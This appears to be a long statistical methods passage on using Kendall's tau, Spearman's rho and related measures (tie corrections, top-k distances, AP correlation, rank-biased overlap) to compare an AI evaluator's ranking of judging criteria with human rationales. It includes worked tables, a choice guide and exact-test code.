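Suppose an evaluator ordered the criteria at random. Counting how many of the possible orders have each value gives the chance of that value. Chastek and Rahman (2005), in *Revisiting the Kendall Tau Statistic and Kendall's Tau Table Giving P-values*, explain the method in Kendall's paper for doing this without listing the orders. Take all the orders of three criteria. One has no reversed pairs, two have one, two have two, and one has three. Now insert a fourth criterion, which belongs at the bottom. In last place it adds no reversed pairs, one place higher it adds one, then two, then three. So write the row of counts four times, shifting it one step each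 time, and add up the columns:

| Reversed pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth criterion in last place | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | | |
| In third place | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | |
| In second place | | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| In first place | | | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All orders of four criteria | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Five shifted copies of the bottom row give the counts for five criteria. In this table, the number of orders with each tau is in brackets:

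| Reversed pairs | Three criteria (6 orders) | Four criteria (24 orders) | Five criteria (120 orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 1 | 0.33 (2) | 0.67 (3) | 0.8 (4) |
| 2 | −0.33 (2) | 0.33 (5) | 0.6 (9) |
| 3 | −1 (1) | 0 (6) | 0.4 (15) |
| 4 | | −0.33 (5) | 0.2 (20) |
| 5 | | −0.67 (3) | 0 (22) |
| 6 | | −1 (1) | −0.2 (20) |
| 7 | | | −0.4 (15) |
| 8 | | | −0.6 (9) |
| 9 | | | −0.8 (4) |
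| 10 | | | −1 (1) |

Rho has a finer scale, with 11 values on four criteria and 21 on five. On three criteria it has four, and they match tau's one for one. These are the numbers of orders with each rho from 0 up, and the negative values mirror them:

| Rho | Three criteria | Four criteria | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
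| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The number of orderings that produce each value of tau rises smoothly to the middle of the range and then falls, but for rho the number goes up and down irregularly. On five criteria, a random order is more likely to have a rho of 0.3 than one of 0.2 or 0.4. This is partly why smooth curves describe rho's distribution badly on short lists.

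### Testing a single list

A significance test gives the probability that a random order would agree with the human order at least as well as the evaluator's does. If the evaluator and the humans rank four criteria identically, that probability is 1/24. A two-sided test also counts orders that disagree equally strongly, which adds the exact reverse and gives p = 2/24 = 0.083. Even perfect agreement on four criteria therefore can't be significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test, and neither can any other result. On three criteria, perfect agreement gives p = 2/6 = 0.33.

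Five criteria can be ordered in 120 ways. If the evaluator's order matches the human order exactly, the two-sided p-value is 2/120 = 0.017, because only the exact reverse is as extreme. Swapping one pair of neighbouring criteria raises it to 10/120 = 0.083, because one order has no reversed pairs, four have one, and another five are equally extreme in the opposite direction. So only the human order and its exact reverse are significant at the 0.05 level.

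This makes the test very demanding. An evaluator that shares the human order could easily swap two criteria by chance and fail if its replies vary as much as those in Freedman and Toni's study. A p-value of 0.083 is therefore no evidence that the evaluator has different priorities.

A one-sided test ignores the reversed orders and halves these p-values, so perfect agreement on four criteria would just pass at 1/24 = 0.042. Rider (1952), in *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, warns readers to check which kind of test they are using. Abdi's table of critical values, for example, is one-sided and lists 0.8 as significant for five items. A one-sided test is defensible if researchers decide in advance to treat a reversed order like a random one. That would be odd here, since an evaluator that put brevity first and accuracy last would be worth reporting.

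Tau and rho can also have different p-values for the same order. BADCE has a two-sided p-value of 28/120 = 0.23 by tau and 16/120 = 0.13 by rho, because fewer orders reach a rho of 0.8 than a tau of 0.6. Anyone who computes both and reports the smaller p-value will find significant agreement too often.

A small p-value is also easy to over-interpret. Rider distinguishes between asking whether a person ranked some objects at random and asking whether two qualities are related in the larger population the objects came from. Only the first question applies here, because A to E are the complete list of criteria, not a sample from a larger one. Ruling out random ranking shows little, since even an evaluator that has never seen the answers might put accuracy first and brevity last.

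### Why software gives the wrong p-value

Most software was written for longer lists. SciPy, a widely used Python library, converts rho into a t statistic and looks that up on a smooth curve:

t = rho × √((n − 2) / (1 − rho²))

According to the documentation for SciPy's `spearmanr`, the p-value it returns is accurate only for very large samples (more than 500 observations). When two lists match perfectly, the t statistic's denominator contains 1 − rho² = 0, so t is infinite and the p-value is zero. But the probability that a random ordering of five criteria produces a perfect match is 1/120.

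Tau has a similar approximation, which divides it by its standard deviation under random ordering, √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))), and treats the result as normally distributed. The table compares both approximations with the exact values:

| Criteria | Evaluator's order | Exact p (tau or rho) | Rho, t approximation | Tau, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Identical | 0.333 | 0 | 0.117 |
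| 4 | Identical | 0.083 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 4 | One neighbour swap | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 5 | Identical | 0.017 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 5 | One neighbour swap | 0.083 | 0.037 | 0.050 |

All the approximate p-values are too low. The worst case in practice may be a single swap of neighbours in a list of five criteria, which gives a rho of 0.9 and an approximate p-value of 0.037. That is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the true p-value is more than twice as high.

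Sources differ on when the normal approximation for tau is good enough. Chastek and Rahman say it works "surprisingly well" even with six items, but Abdi recommends it only above ten. *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, from the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, also uses special tables for four to ten items. The stricter advice seems right for anyone who cares about the 0.05 threshold, because with six criteria and two reversed pairs, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.056 but the normal approximation gives 0.039.

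Some programs avoid this problem. SciPy can compute the exact p-value for tau if there are no ties. R's documentation for its correlation test, as quoted in *simulate spearman*, says that its p-values for rho can be exact below ten items. But *A robust Spearman correlation coefficient permutation test* (2024) describes the test in most statistical software as theoretically incorrect and unreliable in small samples. It's therefore worth checking what a program does before trusting its output.

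The remedy is to list every order and count. One list can stay fixed, because only the relation between the two matters. This Python code finds the p-value of tau for BADCE, with each letter written as its human rank:

```
from itertools import combinations, permutations

def score(order):   # concordant minus discordant pairs
    return sum(1 if x < y else -1
               for x, y in combinations(order, 2))

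observed = abs(score((2, 1, 4, 3, 5)))
scores = [abs(score(p)) for p in permutations(range(1, 6))]
p_value = sum(s >= observed for s in scores) / len(scores)
```

The result is 28/120 = 0.233. The code compares whole-number scores because rounding can make equal taus differ slightly, and the count would then miss some orders. For rho on five criteria, the score can be 20 minus the sum of squared rank differences. Ten criteria have 3,628,800 orders, which an ordinary computer can still check.

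A SciPy function does the same thing, and its documentation demonstrates it on two lists of six numbers. The lists have a rho of 0.77, with a p-value of 0.103 by the exact count and 0.072 by the t approximation.

### Why "strong" agreement depends on the length of the list

In Abdi's example, two experts rank four wines and disagree about one pair. Tau is 0.67, and Abdi writes that the experts "strongly agree", but then shows that a random order would do at least as well one time in six. The two statements are compatible because "strongly agree" refers to how few pairs the experts reversed, while the p-value measures how easily that could happen by luck. But a reader who sees only "strongly agree" will probably assume luck is an unlikely explanation.

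The same tau can be unremarkable on a short list and impressive on a longer one. These figures follow from Chastek and Rahman's exact counts for four to ten items and from the six orders of three:

| Criteria | Pairs | Tau after one neighbour swap | Chance that a random order has tau of 0.6 or more | Lowest tau with two-sided p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 16.7% | none |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 16.7% | none |
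| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 11.7% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.87 | 6.8% | 0.87 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.93 | 1.6% | 0.64 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.96 | 0.8% | 0.51 |

Swapping two neighbouring criteria, the smallest possible mistake, gives a tau of 0.33 on three criteria and 0.96 on ten. If anything above 0.7 counts as "strong", the label for that mistake depends only on how many criteria the researchers chose. Reporting the number of criteria and the number of reversed pairs, for example "two of ten pairs reversed", would be clearer. In a 1904 passage that Hauke and Kossowski quote, Spearman saw no reason to settle for "vague generalities" such as "large", "medium" and "small".

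Collecting rankings from many cases and testing them together is usually a better way to get more evidence than using longer lists. In the table, a list of ten criteria can reach significance with as many as eleven reversed pairs, but people may not have a settled order for ten criteria, and closely related ones are hard to separate.

### Why a tau and a rho are not comparable

If human rationales rank five criteria ABCDE and an evaluator ranks them CABDE, tau is 0.6 and rho is 0.7. A tau of 0.6 from one study and a rho of 0.7 from another therefore don't show that the second evaluator did better. Rider's worked example, also with five objects, has a tau of 0.4 and a rho of 0.6.

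Rho is usually further from zero than tau, even for random orders. With five criteria, the standard deviation under random ordering is 0.5 for rho and 0.41 for tau, so a large rho is less surprising than an equally large tau.

No formula can convert one into the other, because orders with the same tau can have different rhos. For long lists, Hauke and Kossowski cite an inequality that H. E. Daniels published in 1944:

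−1 ≤ 3 × tau − 2 × rho ≤ 1

A tau of 0.6 implies only that rho is at least 0.4. Researchers comparing two studies need the original rankings, or at least the same statistic on lists of the same length.

Hauke and Kossowski suggest that when the two coefficients differ noticeably, it's "probably safer to interpret the lower value". But tau is usually lower simply because of its scale, so people following this rule would choose tau most of the time, whether or not it measures what they care about.

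### Which one to use

Tau is the better default for lists of criteria. It is easy to explain in terms such as "the evaluator agrees with people on eight pairs out of ten", and its exact test is easy to run. Statisticians including Rider and Kendall have long preferred tau. In a 1948 book quoted by Hauke and Kossowski, Kendall wrote that it was better "from most theoretical points of view", although rho was easier to calculate. Computers have removed that advantage.

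Tau also assumes less about the ranks than rho does. Rho treats adjacent ranks as equally spaced and squares the differences between the two rankings, so, like a mean rank, it relies on gaps that may mean little to the annotators.

One misplaced item can also have a large effect on rho. Chastek and Rahman imagine two political candidates who rank ten issues by importance. Tau is 0.38 (two-sided p = 0.16) and rho is 0.36. Much of the disagreement comes from one issue, which one candidate ranks ninth and the other first. Without it, tau rises to 0.67 and rho to 0.77. If the candidates ranked that issue differently only because they understood it differently, rho would have exaggerated their disagreement more than tau. The same could happen with a criterion such as "relevance" if an evaluator understands it differently from the annotators.

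Rho is the better choice when neighbouring criteria are nearly equal in importance and a long move would be a serious error. For example, if people barely distinguish clarity from brevity, swapping them is a minor error, while moving accuracy from first place to last is a serious one. Rho penalises the long move more heavily relative to the swap than tau does. It is also convenient for a panel of annotators, because Kendall's W converts directly into a mean rho. Researchers should choose between tau and rho before they see the results.

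Both statistics give the top and bottom of a list equal weight. Compared with the human ranking ABCDE, BACDE puts completeness above accuracy, and ABCED puts brevity above clarity. Each has a tau of 0.8 and a rho of 0.9, although the mistake about accuracy is more likely to hurt a patient. Distinguishing the two rankings requires a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

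## Ties, unmentioned criteria and the top of the list

Most rationales name one to three criteria and leave the rest unordered, but an evaluator that has to rank five criteria orders all five. Tau and rho need an adjustment to compare a partial ranking with a full one. An evaluator that never contradicts a rationale can score from 0.7 to 1, depending on which of the common adjustments is used.

### One evaluator, four scores

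Suppose an annotator chooses the long ibuprofen answer and explains, "What it says is true, and it mentions the pharmacist." A coder records accuracy (A), then completeness (B). If named criteria matter more than unnamed ones, A ranks above B, and both rank above relevance (C), clarity (D) and brevity (E). This orders seven of the ten pairs and leaves CD, CE and DE tied.

An evaluator that ranks the criteria ABCDE agrees with the rationale on all seven pairs. It gets these scores:

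| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tau without tie correction (tau-a) | 7 / 10 | 0.7 |
| Tau-b | 7 / √(7 × 10) | 0.837 |
| Rho with averaged ranks | 8 / √(8 × 10) | 0.894 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | 7 / 7 | 1 |

Tau-a, Kendall's original formula, counts all ten pairs in its denominator, including the three that the rationale doesn't order. Those three add nothing to the score whatever order the evaluator gives, so the highest possible score is 0.7.

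Kendall introduced tau-b in 1945 to allow for ties. It replaces the ten with the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two lists, √(7 × 10) = 8.37. But tau-b reaches 1 only when both lists have their ties in the same places, so an evaluator that must give a complete ranking cannot score 1 against a list with ties.

For rho, tied criteria share the average of the places they occupy. C, D and E occupy third, fourth and fifth place, so each gets rank 4. Rho is then the Pearson correlation between 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its denominator adjusts for the spread of each list, but the correlation can be 1 only if the two sets of ranks lie on a straight line, and these don't. The shortcut formula for rho assumes no ties, so its result here, 0.9, is slightly too high. The error grows with the number of ties.

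Goodman and Kruskal's gamma divides by the number of pairs that both lists order. Of the four measures, only gamma gives every compatible evaluator a score of 1. But it also lets an evaluator avoid mistakes by leaving criteria tied. Suppose an evaluator gives accuracy a weight of 40 and every other criterion 15. It orders only four pairs, all correctly, so its gamma is 1 even though it weights completeness and brevity equally. Somers' d divides instead by the number of pairs that the human orders, which is seven here, so the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the evaluator has no ties, Somers' d and gamma are equal.

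The highest possible score depends on how many criteria the annotator named:

| Criteria named, out of five | Pairs ordered | Tau-a | Tau-b | Rho | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.894 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a single rationale, this makes little difference to a comparison of evaluators. If none of the evaluators has ties, tau-a, tau-b and gamma share a numerator, and each has a denominator that is the same for every evaluator, so all three rank the evaluators in the same order. Averages over different cases can mislead, however. If annotators name one criterion when they judge medical answers and three when they judge essays, an evaluator that follows every rationale averages 0.632 on medicine and 0.949 on essays by tau-b. Someone could easily conclude that the evaluator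 understands essays better, although the gap comes only from the number of criteria the annotators named.

SciPy's function for Kendall's tau computes tau-b by default, without a warning, and many papers report tau-b without saying whether there were ties. If there are none, tau-b equals plain tau. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for legal questions, reports an average tau-b of 0.800, a rho of 0.886 and a pairwise accuracy of 90% between an evaluator's ranking of six AI models and three experts' rankings. The tau-b and the pairwise accuracy are the same result, because (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

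### When the rationale names one criterion

If the annotator names only accuracy, the human list puts A above four tied criteria. The evaluator's order of the other four then has no effect on any of the measures. Only the place it gives to A counts:

| Evaluator's rank for A | Tau-a | Tau-b | Rho | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
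| 4 | −0.2 | −0.316 | −0.354 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.632 | −0.707 | −1 |

When a rationale names only one criterion, it's better to report the rank the evaluator gave it. "The evaluator ranked the annotator's criterion second" is clearer than "rho was 0.354", and readers won't mistake it for a comparison of two full rankings. Over many cases, researchers can report the average rank and how often the named criterion came first. An evaluator that ordered five criteria at random would give the named one an average rank of 3 and put it first 20% of the time. The photograph experiments by Leisti and colleagues showed that single-reason rationales are common enough for this to matter.

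A rationale can also fail to rank the criteria at all. If the annotator writes "better in every way", all five are tied. Because the human ranks don't vary, tau-b, gamma and rho all come out as zero divided by zero. Tau-a gives 0, which is worse because it looks like a real finding of no agreement. Such cases should count as missing, and a paper should report how many there were. Some programs silently skip undefined values when they calculate an average, so readers may otherwise not know that an average over 500 cases used only 350.

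### Not mentioned and equally unimportant

A tie can mean that the annotator considers two criteria equally important, or that we don't know which one they consider more important. The formulas treat both cases the same way.

The legal experts who wrote Chen and colleagues' rubrics gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with the size showing its importance. In one example about competing claims on a car, two criteria are worth 8 points each and another is worth 10. The two 8s are a deliberate tie. If an evaluator ranks one of those criteria far above the other, it disagrees with the experts, and it makes sense for tau-b to lower its score. To make the test fair, researchers should ask the evaluator for points or weights too, so that it can express a tie.

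An annotator who writes only about accuracy and completeness may still have a firm order in mind for relevance, clarity and brevity, so leaving them out doesn't mean they are tied. The true tau between the annotator and an evaluator that answers ABCDE ranges from 0.4 to 1 across the six possible orders of those three criteria, with an average of 0.7. Tau-a is also 0.7, so when criteria are unmentioned, it can sensibly be interpreted as the average tau over all the complete orders that fit the rationale. Reporting the range from 0.4 to 1 beside it would show how much the true tau could vary with the order the annotator left out.

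A more serious problem is that six of the seven ordered pairs in the example come from assuming that A and B matter more than everything the annotator left out. Only the order of A and B comes from the annotator's words, and even that relies on order of mention. The two ibuprofen answers are equally relevant, so an annotator could care about relevance more than anything else and still not mention it here.

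Clarity and brevity both favoured the short answer, but the annotator chose the long one. If the annotator weighed all four criteria, this suggests that accuracy and completeness together outweighed clarity and brevity together. Clarity could still outweigh either accuracy or completeness alone. For example, with weights of 3 for accuracy, 3 for completeness, 4 for clarity and 1 for brevity, the long answer wins by 6 to 5.

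Without the assumption, the rationale orders only one pair of criteria, and the evaluator scores either 1 or −1. Researchers can avoid much of this by asking annotators, after they comment, whether the other criteria mattered less or the answers didn't differ on them. If it's too late to ask, they can at least leave out criteria on which the two answers are equally good. In the ibuprofen case, this removes relevance and leaves five ordered pairs among four criteria.

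### Comparing the tops of two lists

Sometimes both lists are incomplete. An evaluator asked for its three main reasons may name some that the annotator didn't, and vice versa. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, adapted Kendall's tau to this situation for search engines, where people see only the first ten results from each engine. Their method counts disagreements across every pair of items that appear in either list, so a lower number means closer agreement.

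Suppose the annotator's top three are A, B, C and the evaluator's are D, A, E:

| Where the two criteria appear | Penalty | Pairs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both are in both lists | 0 for the same order, 1 for opposite orders | none |
| Both are in one list, and only one of them is in the other | The listed criterion counts as higher than the missing one, then as above | AB, AC and AE cost 0, AD costs 1 |
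| Each is in a different list | 1 | BD, BE, CD and CE cost 4 in total |
| Both are in one list and neither is in the other | p | BC and DE cost 2p in total |

The total is 5 + 2p. Only the last row of the table leaves a choice, because the evaluator didn't list B or C and nobody can tell whether it would put them in the annotator's order. The paper's "optimistic approach" sets p to 0, counting a disagreement only if it is certain, and gives 5 disagreements in ten pairs. The "neutral approach" sets p to 1/2 and gives 6. Fagin and colleagues prove that the optimistic distance is the smallest possible over all ways of completing the two lists, and that the neutral distance is the average.

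The same rules work when the annotator names A and B and the evaluator ranks all five. An evaluator that answers ABCDE has a distance of 3p. With p = 1/2, that is 1.5 disagreements out of ten, which on tau's scale is 1 − 2 × 1.5/10 = 0.7, the same as tau-a. With p = 0, the optimistic version, the score is 1. Gamma is also 1 here, but it leaves out the open pairs, while the optimistic version counts them as agreements. The two scores differ for an evaluator that answers CDEBA, which contradicts the annotator on all seven ordered pairs. Its gamma is −1, but its optimistic score is −0.4.

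The neutral version is therefore the safer default. R Documentation's *Kendall2Lists* describes a function that compares partial lists of different lengths, with p = 0 as the default. The page warns of a "potential problem" with other values, so it would be sensible to check the function against a small example worked by hand.

Another option is to cut the evaluator's list down to the number of criteria that the annotator named. If the annotator names A and B and the evaluator ranks those two first, the distance is 0 and no ceiling applies. But this discards the order of the remaining criteria. ACBDE and ACDEB both become AC, so an evaluator that ranks completeness (B) third gets the same score as one that ranks it last.

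The distance between two lists can also be greater than the total distance going through a third. AB and AC are 1 apart, and AC and CD are 2 apart, but AB and CD are at least 4 apart. This happens because the set of items changes from one comparison to the next, and it would make it harder to group evaluators by how close their lists are. Fagin and colleagues also give a version of Spearman's footrule that avoids the problem. It puts every missing item in position k + 1, just below the end of the list, and then adds up the differences in position.

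### Giving more weight to the top

Compared with the ranking ABCDE, BACDE and ABCED get the same score from tau and rho, although BACDE swaps the top two criteria and ABCED swaps the bottom two. In *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) proposed a measure that scores them differently. They called it AP correlation after average precision, a standard score for search results.

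Tau treats every pair of criteria alike. For AP correlation, you first pick a criterion at random from the evaluator's list (any except the top one), then pick one of those above it, and check whether the human list has the two in the same order. As a formula,

AP correlation = 2/(n − 1) × (sum of c/(i − 1) for places i = 2 to n) − 1

where c is the number of criteria above place i that the human list also puts above the criterion in place i. For five criteria there are four fractions to add up:

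| Evaluator's order | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Sum | AP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 0/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| ABCED | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 3.75 | 0.875 |

The criterion in second place has only one criterion above it, so getting that pair wrong reduces its fraction to zero. The criterion in fifth place has four above it, so one mistake lowers its fraction by a quarter.

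Yilmaz and colleagues examined a shortcut for ranking the search systems entered in a yearly contest. Its tau with the official ranking was 0.733 over the whole list, but 0.955 among the ten worst systems and −0.378 among the ten best, which means the top ten were closer to reverse order than to the official one. AP correlation over the whole list was 0.609, lower than tau because the mistakes were concentrated at the top. When mistakes are spread evenly, the two measures have the same expected value, so a clear gap between them is a useful but uncertain sign of where in the list an evaluator goes wrong.

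AP correlation depends on which list is used as the standard. If the human order is ABCDE and the evaluator's is CABDE, the result is 0.25 with the human list as the standard and 0.5 with the evaluator's. When comparing an evaluator with people, the human list is the natural standard. Neither the evaluator's stated order nor its revealed order is a natural standard for the other, so it's better to average the two directions, as Yilmaz and colleagues suggest. Their original formula also needs complete rankings, although later versions allow ties.

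With five criteria, AP correlation penalizes a mistake at the top four times as heavily as one at the bottom. That may well be right for search results, since few people look past the first page. For criteria, it depends on how far apart people put the first two. One of the three annotators in the earlier ranking example answered BACED, with completeness above accuracy. Measured against ABCDE, that answer gets an AP correlation of only 0.375, compared with a tau of 0.6. If annotators disagree about which criterion comes first, AP correlation will penalize evaluators most heavily on the same point where people disagree. It is more suitable when nearly all annotators put the same criterion first.

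Researchers can use weights to set which mistakes count most. In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii extend Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule with weights for positions and for individual items. Researchers could then penalize moving accuracy more than moving brevity, wherever the two are in the list. They would need to justify the weights and choose them before seeing the results.

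### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, took a different approach for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items. Their measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), doesn't compare pairs. It looks at the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and each time works out what share of the items the lists have in common. RBO is a weighted average of those shares:

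RBO = (1 − p) × (s₁ + p × s₂ + p² × s₃ + …)

Here s₁ is the share in common at depth one, s₂ the share at depth two, and so on. The setting p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. It can be thought of as the chance that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. This p is unrelated to the penalty p in the top-k distance.

RBO can handle items that appear in only one list, and it gives more weight to the top ranks. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) chose it for these reasons. Their explanations of a classifier's predictions were lists of words in order of importance, and they tested how much these lists changed when they replaced a few words in the text. A replaced word can't appear in the new list, so the old and new lists seldom contained exactly the same words. The paper also describes tau and rho as giving higher ranks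 more influence, but the two swaps in the previous example show that neither does.

RBO seriously understates agreement on short lists, because its weights add up to 1 only over an infinitely long list. If two lists rank the same five items identically, the share of overlap is 1 at every depth, but the sum is only 1 − p⁵. At p = 0.9, a common setting, that is 0.41, because the other 59% of the weight belongs to ranks beyond the fifth.

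The usual remedy is to extrapolate, which means assuming that the overlap at the last rank continues forever. Identical lists then score 1. But two complete rankings of the same five criteria always overlap fully at depth five, even if one is the reverse of the other. Extrapolation therefore adds 0.59 to every score:

| Evaluator's order | Plain sum, p = 0.9 | Extrapolated, p = 0.9 | Extrapolated, p = 0.5 |
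|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABCED | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BACDE | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Random order (average) | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| EDCBA | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Random orderings of five criteria get an extrapolated RBO of 0.82 on average, so a score of 0.82 is not evidence of agreement. Lowering p helps. Burger and colleagues set it so that the top two, three or five words carried 90% to 95% of the weight, depending on the dataset. At p = 0.5, the first two ranks carry about 89% of the weight and the scores spread out much more, but swapping the first two criteria halves the score. RBO has no real advantage over AP correlation for a fixed list of five criteria. It is useful when the evaluator and the annotator name their own criteria and their lists differ in content and length. Even then, a paper should give the value of p, say whether the score is extrapolated,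 and report the average for random lists.

### The case against rank correlation

Some researchers think rank correlation is the wrong tool for comparing explanations. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) studied methods that score how important each token (a word or part of a word) was to a language model's classification of a text. Earlier papers had evaluated new methods by their rank correlation with established ones. The researchers compared six methods on two small models and five datasets, using Kendall's tau over all the tokens in each text.

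For DistilBERT, the more modern of the two models, almost none of the methods agreed strongly with each other. Even two versions of the same method, SHAP, had an average tau of only 0.04 to 0.18 between them. For one sentence from a film review, the average tau across all methods was 0.01, although the methods highlighted roughly the same words. For example, almost all of them marked "technically" as important.

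Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations (those built from the weights a model's attention gives each token). They give three reasons. The established methods don't agree with one another, so it makes little sense to require a new one to agree with them. Similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. And several rankings of the tokens can be equally plausible, so there may be no single ideal explanation for a method to match.

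The point about similar explanations is much weaker for five criteria than for a sentence. Most words in a sentence hardly affect the result, so their order is close to random, and they make up most of the pairs. Suppose two lists agree on the top two items and order everything else at random:

| Items in the list | Pairs that involve a top-two item | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a sentence) | 37 of 190 | 0.19 |
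| 10 | 17 of 45 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |

Disagreement about unimportant criteria can hide agreement about the top ones in a list of ten, but not in the same way in a list of five, which is another reason to keep lists of criteria short. The table also suggests that random order among the unimportant words wasn't the only cause of the tau of 0.01, since tau would probably have been higher if the methods had fully agreed on even two words of a 20-word sentence. They must have put the highlighted words in different positions, or ordered the other words in partly opposite ways.

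Established methods disagree, which is a problem for anyone who treats one ranking as the truth about a model. This affects comparisons of an evaluator's stated order with its revealed order, because the revealed order is an estimate and another way of inferring it could give a different result. The disagreement matters less when researchers only want to know whether an evaluator's order resembles a human one, which is what a rank correlation measures.

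The doubt about a single ideal explanation applies fully to human rationales. Neely and colleagues point out that annotators may recognise a few decisive words but have no idea how to rank the others. They also left out a benchmark with human annotations because the annotations didn't cover every token and so couldn't provide a ranking. Similarly, a rationale that names two criteria out of five doesn't rank the other three. Tie corrections let researchers calculate a score anyway, but they can't supply the missing preferences.

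Their alternative is to try several explanation methods and have people check whether the results fit human intuition for the task. This is reasonable for choosing a tool, but it would be a poor replacement for a rank correlation here, because an evaluator's explanation can easily seem sensible to people without matching its verdicts.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations of the same prediction disagree (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information and counted different sets as a disagreement. Nineteen looked at whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit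 score in a loan decision. Almost nobody compared the importance values, because different methods calculate them on different scales.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The main ones are easy to apply to criteria:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of the top k that both lists contain, in any order.
- **Rank agreement:** the share of the top k that both lists contain in exactly the same place.
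- **Sign agreement:** the share of the top k that both lists contain and count in the same direction.
- **Pairwise rank agreement:** the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order, among features chosen by the user.

A fifth measure combines sign and rank agreement, and the sixth is Spearman's rho on the chosen features. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement is Kendall's tau on a different scale.

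Rank agreement is too strict for most purposes. If the human order is ABCDE and the evaluator's is EABCD, no criterion is in the same place and rank agreement over the full list is 0, although the lists agree on six of ten pairs. Sign agreement is useful because it detects when an annotator wanted a shorter answer and the evaluator a longer one, a difference that all the correlations miss if both rank length second.

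Feature agreement is useful when an annotator names criteria without any clear order, but chance can make it look high. Two random selections of two criteria from five overlap by 40% on average, and selections of three overlap by 60%. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features on a dataset of criminal defendants. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values for feature agreement than for most of their other measures, but chance alone could explain this.

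### Choosing a measure

| What the human data look like | What to report |
|---|---|
| A complete ranking without ties | Tau and the number of reversed pairs |
| A complete ranking in which annotators agree on what comes first | Tau, with AP correlation beside it |
| Tiers, points or weights with deliberate ties | Tau-b, with the evaluator also free to give ties |
| Two or three criteria in order, the rest unmentioned | Agreements minus reversals, divided by the pairs the human orders, with the number of those pairs |
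| One criterion | Its rank in the evaluator's list |
| Several criteria in no clear order | Feature agreement, with the level expected by chance |
| The top few criteria from both annotator and evaluator | The top-k distance with p = 1/2, and with p = 0 as the lower limit |
| Criteria that annotator and evaluator each chose freely | Extrapolated RBO with a low p, and the average for random lists |
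| Criteria with a direction, such as "too long" | Sign agreement beside any of the above |
| No criteria, or all of them equal | No score, only the number of such cases |

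## Combining many short lists and testing the result

A single list of five criteria is weak evidence, but a few hundred lists can reveal even slight agreement between the evaluator and the human rationales. However, an evaluator that gives the same sensible order every time, without looking at the answers, can reach a high average agreement. To interpret an average, researchers need to know what such an evaluator would score on the same data and how well people agree with one another.

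### Three ways to combine cases

A *case* here means one question with its answers, the human order of criteria and the evaluator's order. Suppose a dataset has three cases:

| Case | Human order | Evaluator's order | Pairs in the same order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | CBAED | 6 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | CBAED | DABCE | 3 of 10 | −0.4 |
| 3 | DABCE | ABCDE | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |

The simplest summary is the mean of the taus, (0.2 − 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.07. It counts every case equally and shows how closely the evaluator follows the human order in a typical case. For long documents, Chen and colleagues similarly compute rho and tau-b for each question, then average each across questions.

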